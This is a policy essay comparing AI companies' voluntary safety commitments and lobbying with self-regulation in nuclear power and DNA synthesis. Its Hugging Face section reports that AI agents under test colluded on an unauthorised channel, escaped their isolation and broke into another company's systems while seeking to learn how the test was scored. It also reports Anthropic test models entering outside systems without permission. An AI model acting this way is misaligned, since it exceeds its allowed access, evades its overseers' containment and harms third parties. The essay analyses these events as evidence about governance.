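The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed INPO with its power to close plants. INPO kept its grades secret from the public but told the NRC about serious problems. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on duty. These warnings led the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a plan to restart, a panel convened by INPO condemned it so strongly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO could not have closed the plant itself, but without INPO the NRC might have found it harder to discredit the managers in front of their peers.

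American nuclear plants became safer by several measures. They had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and a measure of workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. How much of this INPO caused is hard to tell, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and a plant that runs reliably also earns more. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Project on Government Oversight, accused the NRC of favouring the industry and leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. These criticisms are difficult to answer because secrecy prevents outsiders from checking INPO's grades against what happened at the plants.

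### Synthetic DNA

Biologists can now order custom DNA from companies online, so a criminal might try to order parts of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, many companies compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity when they find a match. Several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening method. But screening takes time and money, and a company that skips it can charge less. Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, says most of these companies are "good actors" but some are not, according to ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026).

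A few careless companies matter more in the DNA trade than they do with pollution. The air gets much cleaner if nine chemical companies out of ten cut their emissions, but a customer refused by nine DNA companies can still buy from a tenth. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy to stop an attacker from finding out which companies would let an order through.

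Some leading DNA synthesis companies have asked for a law. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill in January 2026 to require screening nationally. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, joined him. Cotton's office lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. These companies have a reason to want competitors to pay for screening too, which fits both explanations for AI companies' requests. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support as one source of the policy's momentum and regulatory capture as one of its risks.

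California acted first when its governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that forbids companies to make or sell synthetic DNA in the state unless they follow a 2024 federal screening framework. The framework was guidance, but the law treats each "should" in it as a requirement, according to the text on GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a full year. Anthropic supported the bill, and nobody had registered opposition by June, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). Supporters argued that many companies already followed the framework and that enforcement would hold their competitors to the same standard.

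On 5 November the federal government made DNA screening a condition of research funding, much as the NIH had done with gene splicing. Wang Fang (王, 2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that federally funded scientists must buy from approved suppliers, with the rules taking effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but noted that it leaves out everyone without federal money and that attackers might evade it by splitting an order among suppliers. The policy also does not cover DNA-making machines that laboratories already own. NIST must carry out much of the work, and it is unclear whether it will get enough money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that covering privately funded buyers nationwide would take an act of Congress.

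Voluntary screening left gaps for 17 years, but it also produced the methods that the new rules require. Legislators could write a law quickly because companies had already shown that screening was practical. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that self-regulation would help prepare for AI legislation in the same way.

### Which of the conditions frontier AI meets

The table compares the four programmes on the conditions that seem to have mattered most, and adds frontier AI as it stood in late 2026.

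| | Regulator ready to act | Penalty that hurts | Shared reputation | Measurable performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Yes, the main funder | Loss of grants | Yes | Poor, with no accidents to count |
| Responsible Care before certification | Not for its codes | None in practice | Yes | Yes, for pollution |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Insurance costs, dismissal or shutdown | Yes | Yes |
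| DNA screening before the 2026 rules | No | None | Partly | Yes, by placing test orders |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Few | Partly | Poor |

Chemical companies' shared reputation gave them a reason to start Responsible Care, but it was not enough to make self-regulation work, because they could protect that reputation by changing what people thought of them as well as by polluting less. Nuclear companies were less able to do this because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could see what was happening inside their plants. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company but do not belong to the industry.

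Frontier AI has few such outsiders. The American government's interventions in the summer of 2026 gave companies some reason to fear it, but no federal agency has standing authority to inspect them as the NRC inspects reactors. In September, California's governor signed two laws that set criteria for independent AI verification bodies and create a register of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both, while a software trade association objected that California was setting its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

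The penalties are also weak. A company that left the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling its models, whereas a nuclear company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. AI companies do not insure one another, and no law makes them share the cost of a competitor's accident. A law like the Price-Anderson Act would give each company a direct financial reason to want the others to be careful. An industry-funded standards body like the one Hassabis proposed would have a similar effect only if companies lost money or market access after a bad review.

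AI companies' reputations are tied together less closely than those of nuclear companies. A catastrophe caused by one AI company would probably bring strict laws for all of them, but when one has a scandal, its customers can switch to a competitor the same day. Rees noted that regulation had reduced competition among nuclear companies, so they lost little by helping a rival run its plant better. AI companies also guard their training methods closely and might refuse to let inspectors from competing firms see them. The oil spill commission expected the same problem with oil drilling technology. Embedded evaluators who work for none of the companies would avoid this problem.

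Measurement may be the hardest condition for AI self-regulation to meet. Nuclear inspectors could count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and anyone can test a DNA synthesis company's screening by placing an order. AI testers cannot yet rule out that a model is dangerous, so a 1-to-5 grade like those INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, gave power plants would be much less informative. INPO also had time to improve. It took a few years to set up its own inspections and more than eight to show at Peach Bottom that it could help remove a company's managers. Amodei's September 2026 warning about AI agents covered only the next six to twelve months.

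## What AI companies' voluntary promises have delivered

AI companies have been making safety promises to governments since July 2023, long enough to compare many of the promises with what the companies then did. This comparison can help explain why they ask for regulation. If competition stops companies from being careful, they would likely keep promises that demand little and weaken more demanding ones. If they want commercial advantage, they would likely make promises that improve their reputation, demand little and persuade legislators to wait. Both explanations predict many weak promises, so steps that put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals are better evidence of its motives.

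### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their model weights, the files that let anyone who copies them run a trained model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

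The commitments were loosely worded. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company could launch a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best at the time, without the commitments applying to it. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Other promises are so vague that they are almost impossible to break. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", with no definition of what power such a team should have.

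Sixteen companies made more definite promises in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the level at which it considered risks intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so, but decided for itself where to set the limit.

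The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI, dates from 29 September 2026. It fills two pages, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Six company leaders signed it with Trump: Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not on the list. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

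1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

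Pichai said these processes resembled the financial controls that large corporations use, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). But a 2002 American law, passed after the Enron scandal, requires listed companies to have such controls, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The Accord has nothing similar. Its board committees may also be weaker than they sound. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so he can replace any director who displeases him.

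| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Deadline | None, though companies were to start immediately | February 2025 for the safety framework | None |
| Who checks that a company complied | Nobody | Nobody | An outside auditor, whom the company apparently chooses |
| What the public sees | Reports on each model's abilities, limits and tests | The safety framework | Nothing required |
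| Penalty | None | None | None |

The Accord improves on the earlier promises by asking outsiders to check a company's controls as well as its models. But companies do not seem to have to publish the results (TechSpot (2026), *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*), so the public may never learn what an auditor found. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they receive. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono (2026)), from the libertarian Cato Institute, was friendlier. It called the document a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered.

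Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry, but the White House did not announce its members or powers. A broken promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

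Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. This fits the commercial explanation, since a company gains goodwill by promising what it already does. The case that the companies were deliberately forestalling regulation is weaker. Trump had said the same day that he would never stifle AI, so they had little federal regulation to forestall, and the Accord includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the Accord as a start.

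### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether the 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives only the staff who need it access to its model weights. They collected what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, giving a point wherever the documents showed it had done what it promised. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the others.

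The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's body for sharing safety practices, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the rest. That comparison is partly unfair to the rest, because the White House asked the same things of every company, including some that mostly do not develop models.

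The results for individual questions are more revealing than the totals.

| What the company had to show | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Its tests cover all the risks on the White House's list | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
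| It empowers a trust and safety team | 2 (Google and Inflection) |
| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 (Anthropic) |
| It helps citizens understand AI | None |

Every company reported what its models could do, and these reports also serve as advertising. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17 percent and zeros for 11 of the 16. Amodei asked the Senate to require strict cybersecurity from frontier developers in the same month that seven companies promised to protect their weights.

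The study's main limitation is that it counts only what companies chose to publish. A company might guard its model weights well but say nothing because a detailed description could help a thief, while another might publish an impressive policy and ignore it. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children through a partnership with child safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images partly because half of them made no models that produce either.

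The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise on what they did about each part of it. The six companies that signed the Accord a year later did not promise to publish such a report.

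By these scores, companies did the most where customers would reward them and the least where the work was expensive or invisible. This pattern fits both explanations for the companies' requests, since a careful company under pressure and a cynical one would each behave this way. But the high scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count against the simplest cynical view, that the companies asking most publicly for rules do the least without them.

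### How competition changed the safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to apply a matching level of protection when a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and to pause the training of more powerful models if the protections were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks over the next eight months, before all developers were asked for one at the Seoul summit.

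Companies' record since Seoul is mixed. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published a framework, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. xAI met the February deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, and published one weeks later. In August, *Time* reported that 60 British legislators had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment, which Google denied.

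Some companies' frameworks take account of what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and stay more careful than the other developer. This is sensible if the other company's model has already made the dangerous capability available to everyone. But if every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one would determine when the others could loosen their rules.

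Anthropic loosened its own rules too. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access to the company's systems.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the strictest measures in the second group. The company still says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also added duties, including publishing regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals.

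Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors carried on. The company added that the science of testing had turned out less clear than it had hoped in 2023. A commitment to pause if a model is dangerous is hard to follow when tests can neither confirm nor rule out the danger. Anthropic had also thought governments might turn its policy into law, but they mostly had not.

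Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, thought the change was understandable but a bad sign, because it suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind AI's abilities. He also worried that danger might now grow gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. Everyone can see when a company crosses a fixed threshold, though the threshold may be crude. The new conditions depend on Anthropic's own judgement of its lead and of the risk, so the company could always conclude that one of them did not apply.

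Kaplan's reason is almost exactly the collective-action argument. The episode is good evidence that a frontier company finds it hard to bind itself when its rivals are free. It also shows how a voluntary promise can mislead people. For more than two years, Anthropic benefited from its reputation as the company that had promised to pause, and it dropped the promise when keeping it might have become expensive. Anyone who opposed a law in 2024 because Anthropic had already committed itself would have been relying on a promise that lasted about another 18 months.

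### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

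The attack was a severe test of OpenAI's internal controls. The company was deliberately measuring a dangerous ability, so it knew what might go wrong. It had built barriers between the agents and between the agents and the outside world, but both sets of barriers failed. When the attack happened, OpenAI was testing its models for hacking ability, as it had promised to do in 2023. The White House commitments contained a lot about finding dangerous abilities before release but little about keeping an experiment from escaping.

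*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that staff had warned OpenAI's executives about security months earlier and that the executives brushed the warnings aside. Duball adds that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one of the five points that OpenAI failed to earn was for empowering its trust and safety teams. That score described what OpenAI had published by 2024, so it did not predict the attack, but it identified the kind of weakness that these reports describe.

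Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino connects these events to the Accord's clause about models that hack in unintended ways. The Accord might have helped at OpenAI if the internal team it describes could have stopped the tests. It says that companies should "empower" such a team to get problems fixed, but it does not say that the team can overrule an executive who wants to move quickly.

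The emails are some of the best evidence for the competitive explanation, because they show a company that had publicly asked for regulation putting speed ahead of caution. They do not prove that rivals caused the rush, since a company may also rush because it is badly run. The attack also shows why a company's private interest is a poor guide to how careful it should be, since much of the immediate harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in the experiment. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of that harm, and Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer fraud law.

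OpenAI became more cautious afterwards, at least for a time. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The next day Altman said the company was pacing itself, "which includes sometimes not training a model". He also said OpenAI would delay going public until it could make confident decisions about safety. The delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, according to Basu.

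### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, Amodei explained why a company's own reports are not enough, even when they run to hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem because they can look for what the company left out.

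Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees received roughly the same access as Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works on agreed subjects and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

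| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One organisation, six people | Four organisations |
| Access | Roughly that of an employee | Within an agreed scope |
| Can the company remove material? | Yes, through narrow redactions | Yes, if it is confidential |
| Can it affect the timing? | Not stated | It can request a delay |

These limits are partly reasonable, since an evaluator should not publish a security flaw before the company has fixed it, or a training method that a rival could copy. But "confidential" can cover almost anything inside an AI company, including facts that are merely embarrassing, and a delay can matter a great deal when models improve in weeks. Readers could judge the redactions better if evaluators always said how much the company had removed and why. An agreed scope can also keep problems from being found at all, because an evaluator allowed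 to examine only some subjects might never discover what the company would want to hide.

METR can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to do anything, whereas the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison can demand changes but keep most of their findings secret. METR's influence therefore depends on whether customers, investors or governments react to what it publishes. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. This gave the public an outside estimate of something it could not previously check. But the finding supported what Amodei had been saying since September, so it was a weak test of METR's independence compared with a report that contradicted him.

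Anthropic's decision to invite evaluators in is hard to explain as a way of burdening rivals, since it committed itself before anyone else had to follow. Shortly before selling shares to the public, it accepted the risk that outsiders would find something damaging. But it also gained a reputation for openness while investors were deciding how far to trust it.

OpenAI followed about a month later, which gives some support to Amodei's claim that good practices spread between companies. But OpenAI had other reasons to follow. Its agents had attacked another company, it faced lawsuits, and it had signed an Accord that asked for outside evaluators.

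### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

In an essay on 30 November 2026 that also proposed legislation, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the company had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and better alignment, meaning that the models reliably do what their developers intend. He wrote that no accident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

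*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would lose nearly half that lead by halting all progress for six weeks. It would lose between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over a Chinese company six to twelve months behind.

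The real cost is probably lower, because Anthropic did not halt all progress. Its researchers could keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning, and its chips could serve customers or run other experiments. The company made other sacrifices, though. It delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

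Anthropic said the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but it had good commercial reasons to do some of that work anyway, because its value depends on keeping its model files secret. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's account of when training would otherwise have begun. Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares were up about 8 percent early on the day of the announcement, though the rise could have had other causes.

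The delay is still the strongest evidence in this record that Anthropic will give up some of its lead without a law requiring it to. In February the company withdrew a promise to pause, and nine months later it voluntarily did something close to pausing. This time Anthropic could choose when to stop, for how long, and which kind of work to stop. The old promise would have mattered most if the company had wanted to continue when its own rules required it to stop. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's record as a whole, which he says includes right decisions that required sacrifice, wrong ones that required less, and others that circumstances forced on it.

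Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait across the industry would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If the effect shrank in proportion, an industry-wide 14-day wait would delay it by roughly a month, and Anthropic waiting alone would delay it by less.

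Amodei defends even a short wait because it stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The wait may change little if the company already spends two weeks testing a new model before its researchers rely on it. Lifland thinks the whole approach is too modest. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants companies to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international agreement.

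The gap between 14 days and 60 fits the collective-action argument, but a company that only wanted credit for caution might also choose a short wait. That motive makes it harder to explain why Amodei called for a legal wait at least four times as long. However, his recommendation places no burden on Anthropic until a legislature acts on it, and the company has so far agreed only to the 14 days.

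## What the companies did when bills were written

Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait is still a proposal, but legislators have turned other ideas for regulating AI into bills. In letters about those bills, the companies named the clauses they wanted to keep or remove. These letters are better evidence of what a company wants than a speech is, because a company can ask for regulation in general without agreeing to any particular duty.

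### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use. A system for choosing between job applicants, for example, was "high risk", so its provider had to meet strict requirements on transparency and human oversight. Legislators then had to decide what to do about general-purpose models, which have many uses, from choosing between applicants to writing poems.

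In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page white paper on the EU's proposed AI Act. Perrigo (2023) obtained documents through freedom of information requests and published the paper in *Time*, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not itself high risk, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted to exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions. Finally, it asked that developers be allowed to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment, which would have improved safety as well as reduced the regulatory burden.

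The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave powerful general-purpose models their own category with fewer duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said of OpenAI. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the heaviest duties on companies that apply a model rather than those that build it, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

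Perrigo contrasted this lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation. OpenAI may have changed its mind, since the white paper came about eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and the company released ChatGPT in between. A change of mind is a weaker explanation for Altman's remarks in London in May 2023, the same month he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He later withdrew the warning.

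The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, secure them and report incidents, among other duties. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply. OpenAI, which had fought an earlier approach to regulating its models, signed the code, as did Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

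### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was a more direct test because it dealt with the catastrophes that Altman and Amodei had described to Congress. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety protocol.

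The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack or from an AI acting largely on its own; or other comparably grave harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have sued developers, and the law would have protected employees who reported violations.

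SB 1047 was clearer about customised models than Anthropic's June 2026 framework. A company that customised someone else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if the customisation used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Most of the small custom models that Sacks worries about would have fallen far below both thresholds.

An analysis for a California State Assembly committee presented the bill as a response to a June 2024 complaint by current and former OpenAI employees that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

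#### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic (2024) told legislators on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written but would if they made a long list of changes. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety protocol before any disaster. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy had taken months to write and was still ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product.

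Anthropic wanted each company to write its own safety protocol. Under its proposal, the state could punish a company that published no protocol, ignored it or lied about it, and could step in if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist directly caused the harm.

If a developer's protocol had tested for biological dangers with only twenty multiple-choice questions, the original bill would have let the attorney general sue as soon as the weakness became known. Under Anthropic's version, the state would usually have had to wait, but after an attack the victims' lawyers could have used the weak test against the company in court.

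A year earlier, Amodei had asked the Senate to require tests that models must pass before release, a form of enforcement before harm occurs. In its letter, Anthropic cited that testimony as evidence of the danger but asked for a different remedy. The company had a reasonable explanation, because it had learned from its own policy how hard such standards were to write. But it had also grown and had more products that a regulator could delay.

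Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's requests. The table compares the requests with the bill as passed, based on a second letter from Amodei and the bill's text.

| What Anthropic requested | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
| Abolish a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly, because the attorney general could still ask a court to stop violations |
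| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding liability | Yes |
| Stop requiring data centres to check who their largest customers are | No |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | No |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | No |

In the second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Amodei called the burden feasible for companies like his. He also wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. He asked for compulsory outside testing in June 2026, almost two years later, so his explanation for changing his position has some basis in what he wrote before the change.

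Anthropic's support was lukewarm and came after it had helped to weaken the bill. The bill also centred on a safety protocol, which Anthropic already had, so its support is consistent with a commercial motive. But Anthropic had promised its support only if legislators made every change it wanted. They made about half, and it still leaned in favour, while its largest competitors opposed the bill.

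#### OpenAI's opposition

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day. The company supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It gave these reasons:

- Biological, chemical and nuclear threats concern national security, and federal agencies know more about them.
- States would compete with those agencies for scarce experts.
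- A patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken America against China.
- Engineers and companies might leave California.

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to having state officials enforce safety protocols. But it did not call any of the bill's duties unreasonable, and its chief executive had asked for a stricter licensing system fifteen months earlier.

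A company can easily defend preferring federal law when the danger crosses state lines, but the preference is more convincing if the company also works for a federal law that would bind it. In its letter, OpenAI supported three federal bills, none of which, as OpenAI described them, would have required a developer to do anything. One would have given legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models by agreement with their developers. Another would have expanded researchers' access to computing, and the third would have paid for AI education.

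#### Other companies and the veto

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta argued that the bill would discourage open-weight releases by holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The argument suited Meta's business, but the problem was real, since a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The final bill's shutdown requirement covered only models the developer still controlled.

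Musk supported the bill, writing that it was a "tough call" and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than twenty years. The bill would have covered large models from xAI as well as OpenAI, which he was suing at the time. But in December 2025 xAI sued California over another AI law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that it might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used for important decisions or sensitive data.

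His point about small models has some merit, but it is an argument for a wider law. His objection about basic functions is weaker. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could do so even if most customers use it to write emails, so a law against catastrophes has to cover the model itself.

OpenAI got the result it wanted, but Newsom rejected the main argument in its letter. He wrote that California did have a role in regulating AI's dangers to national security, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

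### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. The law uses the same measure of training compute as SB 1047, although Newsom had questioned whether compute was the right basis for regulation when he vetoed the earlier bill.

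The new bill kept much of the disclosure required by SB 1047 and dropped most of the rest. Legislators then loosened it further. In July 2025 a committee of the California State Assembly added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. The committee also had developers disclose whether they could shut down a model, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. An earlier version called for outside audits from 2030, but the final version did not.

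New York's RAISE Act changed even more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing the act in December. They removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the act into line with SB 53. They also created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

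| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
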